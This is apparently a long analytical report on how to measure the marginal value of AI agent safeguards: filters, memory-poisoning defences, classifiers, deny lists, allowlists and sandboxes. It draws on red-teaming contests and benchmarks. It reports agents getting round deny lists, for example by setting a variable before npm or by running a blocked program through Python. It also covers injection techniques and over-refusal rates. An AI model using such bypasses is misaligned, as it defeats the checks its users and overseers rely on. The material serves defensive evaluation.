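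Exempting safe actions, as auto mode does in its first step, can reduce false positives with even less loss of security. When Shavit let the agent look up the user's own data without a check, the share of harmless calls that were flagged fell from 25.0% to 13.9%. Attack success, counted at the step that does the harm, stayed at 2.0%. Exempting web page requests as well raised attack success to 5.8%, because a web address can carry stolen data out. Exempting lookups is safe only if reading alone does no harm, so it would not suit a system where an attacker can see what the agent reads.

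The last step lets the agent carry on after a denial, which changes how much harm a false positive does. According to Anthropic, a false block leads to one retry, and the agent usually finds another way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) partly tests this with a guard that enforces written policies on tool calls. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% when each block came with feedback, a difference that could be chance. With a bare denial they completed 68.9%, which was significantly worse than no guard. The guard was blocking real policy violations, so the experiment shows the value of explaining a denial but doesn't measure the harm from false blocks. False blocks also do more harm when they cluster, since three in a row can stop an overnight job that would have continued after three scattered ones.

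### Four memory defences with no attack

Most tests of a safeguard include attacks, which makes it hard to see how the safeguard affects ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content that an agent stores and later treats as fact. The study used only harmless conversations, so every block was a false positive.

To isolate each defence's effect, Bhowmik changed only the defence and kept the agent's model, memory software, retrieval method, answer prompt and grader the same. Each condition ran three times on five long conversations, with 255 questions per run. A logging program labelled every model call as the agent's, the defence's or the grader's, so Bhowmik could count the extra tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) directly. Bhowmik also compared accuracy with the undefended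 agent's, question by question.

One defence searched each conversational turn for eight patterns typical of injected instructions. A provenance check was set to block turns that did not come from the user, but this material contained none. An anomaly detector used a language model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious. The reranker used a model to judge whether to trust each stored memory the agent retrieved.

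| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 turns and 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

The 4.7-point gains are probably not real benefits. Blocking a turn changes what the agent stores afterwards, and the provenance check moved accuracy on one conversation by nine points even though it never blocked anything. With this much noise, the study could not have detected a drop in accuracy of one or two points.

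The reranker dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because the agent retrieved ten memories per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. If the drops had been independent, about 20% of questions would have been affected. The lower actual figure is consistent with Bhowmik's finding that the reranker dropped the same memories repeatedly, 2.4 times each on average. In a sample of 50 drops, 48 had no justification in the memory's content and 26 removed something relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the lost information.

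When Bhowmik stacked all four defences, their token use added up, but stacking had no other measurable effect. Accuracy in every conversation was the same as with the anomaly detector alone. This is weak evidence that false positives don't accumulate, because two of the defences never fired and a third blocked only three turns per run.

Combining the defences did cause a fault. Each defence was software wrapped around the next, but the reranker expected direct access to the memory store. With the other defences in between, it failed on every question, a problem that testing the four separately could not have revealed. Bhowmik noticed because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs. If the reranker had failed silently, the stack would have appeared to work with one defence missing.

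An earlier version of the study overstated how much the reranker lowered accuracy, and the error went unnoticed. That version reported a drop of 4.4 points, but the agents with and without the reranker had used different models to answer. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A filter's false-positive rate depends on the harmless material it screens. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports low rates on one harmless set: 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Shire and Kim (2026) chose harder cases for *PIDS-Bench*. They collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, then tested prompt-injection detectors and general safety filters, at default settings, on those prompts. The catch rates below come from a separate set of injections.

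| Filter | Injections caught | Hard harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Keyword rules | 3.5% | 22.9% |

The keyword rules blocked almost no ordinary text but flagged nearly a quarter of these prompts, and they caught hardly any attacks. A detector that Shire and Kim trained blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections. The researchers warn that none of these figures predicts the rate in normal use. An agent that books travel will rarely read text like the hard prompts, but one that maintains security software may read mostly that kind of text.

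Format also affects false positives. Shire and Kim wrapped hard harmless prompts in JSON (a data format common in tool output), embedded them in other text or put an official-looking prefix in front. Their own detector blocked 81% of the resulting prompts.

The likely reason is that filters learn surface features of attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences reacted to trigger words, the topic and the position of text in the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. The Granite filter's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. The rates of two other filters rose to about 3%, and two more filters never blocked anything.

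The same filter's false positive rate can also be much lower at one point in the system than at another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what a robot agent perceived and 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans.

False positives cause agents to leave work unfinished. In AgentDojo's published runs, which Shavit rescored, a prompt-injection classifier cut attack success from 45.7% to 7.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 67.1% to 42.1%. Another defence, in which a language model chose the relevant tools before the agent started, did better on both measures, with 6.5% attack success and 69.7% of harmless tasks completed.

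### Making the existing filter stricter

Many filters produce a score and block anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless material, and it requires no new software. A new filter with the same two effects has shown its value only if it outperforms lowering the threshold on the existing filter.

Suppose the existing filter catches 80% of dangerous actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones, and adding a second filter raises the totals to 85% and 2%. The second filter is still the worse choice if the builder could catch 88% by lowering the first filter's threshold until it also blocked 2% of harmless actions. To compare the two options fairly, the builder sets a total false-positive rate, tunes the old system alone and then the old and new filters together to reach it, and compares how many dangerous actions each setup misses. Tuning the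 filters together may mean making the old one block less so that the new one can be added without exceeding that rate.

Shire and Kim's results allow a rough version of this test. Lowering ProtectAI's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002 raised its catch rate from 85.8% to 91.3% and its false positive rate on the hard harmless prompts from 21.6% to 32.2%. The stricter setting caught 39% of the injections that the default had missed. A second filter that added as many false positives would be the better choice only if it caught more than 39% of those missed injections.

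Sometimes adjusting a detector's threshold helps little. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none of the detectors could block fewer than 10% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections while remaining accurate overall. In one run of the best detector, 32% of all the hard harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1, well within the range of real attacks. In such cases, a filter that judges something else, such as the agent's proposed action, could help more. Fixed rules often have no threshold, so the alternative to a new safeguard would be a broader rule.

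Comparing filters can mislead when one is set to block more readily than another. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge whether tool calls comply with a company's policies. Training lowered attack success from 19.6% to 8.2%, but the share of harmless episodes with a block rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. The model could also flag a call without blocking it. Counting both blocks and flags, it recognised 96.7% of violations before training and 96.8% after, while the share of compliant calls it wrongly blocked or flagged fell from 6.6% to 5.3%. Much of the apparent improvement in blocking therefore came from the model blocking more readily, and its ability to tell compliant calls from violations improved less.

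Which filter is better can also depend on the false-positive rate a builder will accept. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two classifiers, a small specialised model and Claude Haiku, that decide which permissions an agent's task needs. The small model left less risk when the target was for up to 84% of tasks to run without help, but only Claude Haiku could reach 86% to 90%.

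A builder can also offset the false positives from a new check by removing false positives elsewhere. In Shavit's data, the full audit with an exemption for lookups of the user's own data flagged 31.6% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 32.9% flagged by the tool and argument checks without that exemption. Attack success at the harmful step was also lower, at 2.0% compared with 4.3%. However, the full audit blocked more harmless tasks outright (23.2% compared with 16.2%), so it is the better choice only where sending a call for review is about as bad as blocking it.

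## Attackers who adapt to the safeguards

Most of the miss rates so far come from tests in which the safeguard judges a fixed set of dangerous actions, collected beforehand, once each. This is a fair way to test for honest mistakes, which don't become harder to spot after a filter catches one. But an attacker who fails can use the result to choose the next attempt, so a safeguard's value against attackers depends on how they respond to it.

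### What retrying does to a miss rate

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants tried about 272,000 times to get agents to follow planted instructions without the user noticing, and succeeded 8,648 times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 models, with only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeding. Yet participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The 35% is more relevant than the 0.5% to a builder who expects a persistent crowd rather than a single careless attempt.

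Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack. Real attackers rarely can, so the success rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

However, attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards still lowered the success rate by 21.5 percentage points. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate without safeguards would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, so some cases evidently resisted every attempt. In a restricted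 coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so adding one could not have lowered the measured success rate of that attack.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) was the turning point for testing. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it against that defence, using plenty of computing power. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the 12. For one defence, it rose from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. Of the four filters tested, ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. On a subset of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a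 human contest collectively succeeded in every case.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how much effort it takes to break a defence. Their attack on the filters also used each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they don't measure how often attackers will do so.

Work in 2026 has tried weaker, more realistic attackers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave an automated attacker only six rounds of adjustment and told it only how often each attempt succeeded. Here are four of the ten defences they tested, all protecting an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

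| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard ranks first of the four defences against the fixed attack but third against the adaptive one, so a fixed test can mislead even a builder who only wants to pick the best defence. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, and PIGuard still prevented nearly half of those successes. However, the agent also completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks with PIGuard, depending on the model.

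DRIFT did better because it restricts the agent's tool calls to a plan drawn from the user's request, whereas the other three screen what the agent reads. The difference was largest when users left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. On such tasks the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when users specified everything in the request. Against DRIFT, the attack succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task, though DRIFT too reduced the share of harmless tasks completed, by 18 points on this model.

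Defences that restrict actions have had less adaptive testing than filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most headline results for these defences still come from fixed attacks, as results for filters did before researchers broke those filters. In November, *MetaPI* (2026) reported adaptive tests in which no existing defence combined strong security with strong performance on legitimate tasks.

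An adaptive test can also overstate a safeguard's effectiveness if the attacker is weak. In *MetaPI*, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write attacks. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated search that never found a successful attack and so had nothing to improve on, and the paper does not count that failure as evidence of robustness. Attacks borrowed from another model are no substitute, since *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

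Contests avoid some of these problems because people keep inventing new attacks. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and also runs a bug bounty for production agent harnesses. The bounty is closer to what a builder needs because the harness contains the safeguards.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attacks against several safeguards at once. They put seven safeguards around two older open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The attacker knew which safeguards it faced, and they ran the main searches three times. The study's methods transfer to agents and prompt injection, but its numbers don't, because it covers single-message jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden answers from a model.

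One safeguard was a guard model, a classifier trained on a safety policy. Two were probes that read the chat model's internal activity, and two were statistical filters for unusual text. A refusal prompt instructed the model to be careful, and an aggregator sent the model several altered copies of each request and took a majority vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed asked three questions that people often treat as one:

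- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past two safeguards when attacking each separately?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker beat the assembled stack?

#### The same requests

On Vicuna, pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between the requests that got past them. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise. Using these correlations in the formula for the joint miss rate would treat overlap that exists without any safeguard as a weakness the safeguards share.

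#### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards missed the same prompts by running all seven on the 800 final prompts from one round of attacks. The two probes and the two text filters each blocked between zero and 30 prompts and had no effect on the model's answers to the rest, while the guard model blocked 786.

One probe and one filter blocked no prompts, so their misses were perfectly correlated with each other and with the unprotected model's failures. A builder who didn't run the unprotected model on the same prompts might mistake two ineffective safeguards for two that share a blind spot.

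On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed how many succeeded, since most of those prompts would have failed anyway. A text filter blocked only 295 but stopped more attacks that would have worked. The number of attacks a safeguard blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

#### The assembled stack

The simplest way to predict how a stack will perform is to attack each safeguard separately and count the requests that got past all of them. On Vicuna, this prediction was too optimistic:

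| Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One text filter and the aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to tell the figures apart. None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Six safeguards together beat the best of the six by about 7 points, less than half the 17 points predicted from the separate tests. On Llama-2, the same six let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

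Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attacks could explain much of it. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, two such runs would both succeed on about 67%. Treating those runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore put the attack's success rate against the pair at about 67%, 7 points below the true rate of 74%. The gaps for the four real pairs are about the same size, 7 to 9 points, and whatever their cause, they mean that combining the results of separate tests overstated the protection.

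The false refusals were the same in all three runs, so chance can't explain them. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, but the assembled stack refused 83. The additional 23 had passed every safeguard individually. The refusal prompt and the aggregator change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The formula for combining false positives doesn't allow for such interactions. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals.

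#### A different attack, a different winner

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a different attack. The original, high-budget attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the new, low-budget one tried 24.

| Safeguard | High-budget attack succeeds | Low-budget attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |

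The guard model let through 19% of low-budget attacks but only 3% of attacks with thirty times the budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of the low-budget attacks failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard's marginal value was about three percentage points, down from 71 against the higher-budget attacks. Attacks on the defended model could start from prompts that had already worked on the undefended one, so the true benefit may be somewhat larger.

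The refusal prompt looked useless against the high-budget attack but was the best of the seven safeguards against the low-budget one. A builder who tested against only one attack would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other.

### The model underneath

Even against a fixed attack, a safeguard can add little if the model already resists the attack, as in Shavit's test on GPT-5.2. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Anthropic's auto mode with Auto-review, Codex's reviewing agent. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration.

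| Model | Attack success without the safeguard | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.20 points |

Claude with auto mode had a better final score than the system with Auto-review (0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83%), but Auto-review stopped far more attacks, about 95 of the roughly 137 that succeeded without it. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on the three Claude models succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so even a perfect safeguard could have prevented only about two. Anyone who compares only the final scores credits auto mode with resistance that came mostly from the model.

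The comparison doesn't show which safeguard is better, because each ran on a different company's model. Trajectory Labs would have had to test both reviewers on the same agent to find out. The comparison also covers only prompt injection, and auto mode might help much more against overeager actions.

Anthropic paid for the test and published the results but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs used its own connection between the agents and the browser, so it did not test the safeguards built into either company's browser extension. It had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The attacks were therefore fixed for every product tested, and no attacker adapted to auto mode or Auto-review. The true success rate could also be above zero, even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

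On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He preferred to limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a successful attack could do less damage.

Safeguards may add even less protection to newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of agent safety.

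### Find, fix and retest

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in auto mode's classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

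Apollo retested the classifier on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen set matters because Anthropic could have passed a retest on the shared attacks by learning to recognise those particular examples. The new misses matter too. If an earlier version misses 12 of 100 attacks, and a later version catches half of those but misses 2% of the other 88, the later version gains six catches and loses nearly two. Counting only the newly caught attacks would overstate the improvement by about 40%.

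Anthropic doesn't report another round in which Apollo searched for attacks on the strengthened classifier. The fix held up against other attacks from the same exercise, but an attacker who studied the new version might do better. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the classifier now blocks more harmless actions, so some of the gain could come from making it stricter.

### What a beatable safeguard is still worth

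Another safeguard can help even if attackers who adapt can beat it, because many attackers don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried, but they still recommend filters as one limited part of a defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose nine in ten attackers reuse the fixed attack from Ma and colleagues' test and the tenth uses the adaptive one. With PIGuard, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive one 28%, so the average success rate would be 2.8%. This mix is invented, and a builder would have to estimate the real one from attacks on similar systems.

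A safeguard can also make attacks more expensive. *TRACE* (2026) defines a simple measure of this:

cost per successful attack = average cost of an attempt ÷ attack success rate

Dividing the effort an attacker needs per success with a defence by the effort needed without it shows how much harder the defence makes the attack. In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 5.3 attempts per success without Auto-review and 17.2 with it, more than three times as many.

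Whether that deters an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose a success is worth $100. If each attempt costs $1, the cost per success rises from about $5 to $17, and the attack is still profitable. If each attempt costs $10, it rises from $53 to $172, and a rational attacker gives up. Even a large relative increase in effort can be small in absolute terms. In one test in *PIArena* (2026), the average number of rounds an attack needed ranged from about one to 4.6 depending on the defence, but an average attack took only about eight seconds.

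Some measures include attackers' effort but give it little weight. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reduces an attack's score for each extra query, but with its settings, a successful attack that exhausts its budget still scores at least 0.8 out of 1. This scoring may be useful for comparing attacks, but it would hide most of the value of a safeguard that works by making attackers try harder.

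In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost to attackers of finding a "universal" jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and estimated an average cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

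These estimates depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 tries, while combinations chosen by experts produced 385 in 500. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which might take even less effort. To estimate what a new safeguard adds, a builder would run the same search with and without it and compare the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

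The difficulty of finding an attack matters less if the attacker can reuse it. In the Gray Swan contest, minor variations of one attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker might work hard for the first success and then repeat it a thousand times with almost no effort. Builders should therefore measure the effort needed for the first success separately from the effort needed to repeat it, and track how long they take to block a known attack.

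The value of delaying an attacker depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds. A safeguard that extends the search for a working attack from an hour to a week helps a company that notices and responds within a day, but does little for one that reviews its logs once a month.

Failed attempts can warn the defender, too. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of succeeding and a probability a of setting off an alarm that staff act on, and never does both. If attempts are independent, the chance that the alarm comes before the first success is:

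chance of a warning in time = a ÷ (a + s)

If s is 5.83%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and a is 1%, staff would get a warning in time in about 15% of attacks. Raising a to 10% would increase that to 63%. Making the safeguard harder to beat, so that s falls to 0.5% while a stays at 1%, would increase it to 67%.

The alarm helps only if people act on it. If only 2% of blocks are correct, as in the earlier example with a low base rate, staff may stop investigating them, and *a* falls towards zero. Attackers can also avoid the alarm by practising on their own copy of the product until they find an attack that works.

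A builder can test whether a new safeguard slows attackers or helps the security team notice them sooner by staging attacks on the monitored system with and without it. The testers record the time and number of attempts before the first success, and the security team, which doesn't know the schedule, records when it first notices an attack. A safeguard that leaves the final success rate unchanged may still be worth adding if the team now notices the attack before it succeeds.

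## Deny lists, allowlists and other fixed rules

Fixed rules need no model, add almost no delay and always give the same result for the same input. That consistency also helps attackers, because a command that gets past a rule once will keep getting past it. A rule's marginal value depends largely on whether it is designed to recognise dangerous text or to limit what any command can do.

### How a deny list matches a command

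A deny list holds patterns, and the harness compares each proposed command with them before running it. Anthropic documents the matching for Claude Code in detail. An asterisk in a pattern stands for any text, and the harness handles a shell command in three steps:

1. It splits a chain of commands into parts, so a dangerous command can't hide behind a harmless one.
2. It removes certain prefixes, such as a timer that runs another command.
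3. It compares each part with the deny rules, then with the rules that require it to ask the user, then with the allow rules. The first match in that order decides.

When an agent chains commands together, a deny rule blocks the whole chain if it matches any one of them, while the chain runs without a permission prompt only if every command is allowed. Deny rules are checked first, so a narrower allow rule can't make an exception to one. For example, a rule that denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service also blocks harmless requests to list files until someone rewrites it.

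Deny rules also block commands even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, they apply before the classifier sees the command, and Anthropic says neither the classifier nor the user's intent can override them. A rule against deleting shared branches therefore works even if the classifier misreads what the user wants, but it also stops a deletion the user has clearly requested.

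A rule that matches a command's text can miss other commands that do the same harm. An agent can reach the same result by adding an option in the middle of a command, putting the command in a script or using a different program. In Anthropic's example, a rule against "git push" (which sends code to a server) misses a push with an option before the word "push". The company warns that such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

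Suppose an agent makes 100 mistaken pushes and writes 95 of them in the usual form. A deny rule that matches only that form misses 5% of these mistakes. An attacker who knows the rule can use another form every time, in which case the rule misses all of the attacker's pushes.

### Limits on what the agent can do

An allowlist requires approval for every unlisted command, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising one. If a pattern is too narrow, an allowlist will flag a harmless command, while a deny list will miss a harmful one.

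An allowlist is dangerous when its entries permit too much. Some programs exist to run other programs, so a rule that allows one of them with any arguments allows almost everything. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each combination of outer program and the command it may run.

Path limits restrict which files the agent can read or change, network isolation restricts which outside addresses it can reach, and read-only mode prevents lasting changes. Teaching slides from UT Austin point out that when the operating system enforces these limits, they hold even if the agent is wrong about what it is doing. But each covers only one kind of harm. Network isolation doesn't protect local files, and a path limit that permits edits inside a project won't stop the agent from deleting the project's files.

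Claude Code's path rules can miss what a script does. Its sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Adding either safeguard to the other can therefore close a gap.

Network isolation usually has exceptions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks network access in its sandbox except to a list of approved addresses. The default list in Cursor's *Run Modes* includes GitHub and other sites where anyone can open an account, so an attacker might still be able to receive stolen data there.

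### Nine safeguards, on and off

HarnessSecurity-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, measures such safeguards in real products. It has 23 coding tasks, two to four for each of nine safeguards. Every task includes planted material meant to draw the agent into something the user didn't ask for. One example is a maintenance note that presents deleting data as a necessary step. The user's request is legitimate, and the agent can complete it without doing harm.

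Zhu and colleagues ran the tasks in six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot), all using the same model, GLM-5.2. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs in total. After each run, fixed checks outside the agent's environment measured how much of the task was complete (utility) and how many of the attack's intended effects had occurred (attack success).

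| Safeguard | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny list | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Path limits | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| External tool permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
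| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The ninth setting, automatic approval, removes a safeguard. With it on, 95.6% of attack checks succeeded, compared with 29.2% when a second model reviewed permission requests. The review also lowered utility from 95.4% to 77.1%.

The safeguards in the table can't be ranked against each other, because each faced different tasks and attacks. The table does show how each one affected utility on the tasks chosen for it. Network isolation lowered utility by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 utility checks lost, 161 required network access, so an agent that never needs the network would lose almost no utility. In one task, installing a software package triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network prevented both the theft and the installation, but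 the agent's local code still passed its tests.

Only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without read-only mode. Read-only mode stopped nine of those, but it also caused 367 utility checks to fail, nearly all of which required the agent to change something. It suits an agent that only answers questions about code, but an agent that writes code can't do its job in this mode.

With the allowlist on, half of the attack effects still occurred, and attack success ranged from 18% in Qwen Code to 95% in gptme. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a planted checking program, but the agent later ran it through Python, which was on the allowlist. In another run, the agent finished the same task without the program, so running it had been unnecessary.

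The effect of path limits varied even more. In Codex and gptme they cut attack success from at least 90% to zero, while in Claude Code and Qwen Code they barely changed it, so the 46.9% average doesn't describe any of the four products. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacks worked through helper programs, which a limit on the agent's own file tools may not cover. Codex, by contrast, applied its limit through a sandbox.

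Zhu and colleagues tested project trust by marking the project folder as untrusted. Gemini CLI then refused to start in all 40 runs, which gave it perfect security and no utility. The other four harnesses kept all their utility, and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Zhu and colleagues could switch only one prompt-injection filter on and off, the one in gptme. With the filter on, successful attack checks fell from 16 of 60 to 14 of 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter adds a warning when it finds explicit signs of injection in tool output, but these attacks read like ordinary work instructions.

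Refusals can also make agents work longer. Across the six harnesses, the allowlist more than doubled the model's input, from 35 million to 79 million tokens, mostly because of Claude Code. The deny lists added about 7% in the four harnesses that Zhu and colleagues tested both with and without them.

### Why the deny lists did so well

The whole reduction for deny lists came from one of the two tasks tested. The attack in that task was a planted instruction to copy a secret signing key as part of checking the agent's work. Without a deny list, 100 of 120 attack checks succeeded, and with one, 3 of 120 did. In the other task, the attack failed in every run, with or without the list. The headline figure of 41.7% is the average success rate without a deny list across the two tasks, 83.3% in the first and 0% in the second.

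The benchmark's attacks also favoured the deny lists, because the planted text called for operations that the lists covered and nobody rewrote it after seeing a refusal. An attacker who knew the list could ask for the same key in a form it doesn't match. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the lists would stop such an attacker, though it is relevant to honest mistakes and to attacks copied without changes.

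The contents of the deny list mattered even against this fixed attack. Users can't switch off gptme's built-in deny list, so it has no on/off comparison. On the signing-key task, 24 of 30 attack checks succeeded against gptme, the same number as in Claude Code, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot with their deny lists off.

Utility rose because the attack had been damaging the agent's legitimate work. The task required a report on the checks, and a report that contained the signing key was invalid. When the deny list stopped the agent from copying the key, the report passed. Reports in Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot accounted for 15 of the 29 additional utility checks that passed with the lists on.

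That benefit appears only when an attack would otherwise have succeeded, and every run in the benchmark contained an attack. If only one task in 1,000 contained such an attack, the average gain would shrink from 5.2 percentage points to about 0.005. If the list blocked any harmless commands, it would still reduce utility on the other 999. By contrast, network isolation's 24.5-point loss came from legitimate work, so it would remain on similar tasks with no attack.

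### Cursor withdraws its deny list

In 2025, Cursor offered an automatic mode in which the agent ran commands without asking unless they matched a deny list written by the user. One user had listed npm, a tool for running JavaScript projects, because the agent kept starting a server at the wrong moment. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, the user reported that the agent had started npm anyway by setting a variable earlier in the same command. No attacker was involved. Claude Code now ignores such variable assignments when it checks commands against its deny rules.

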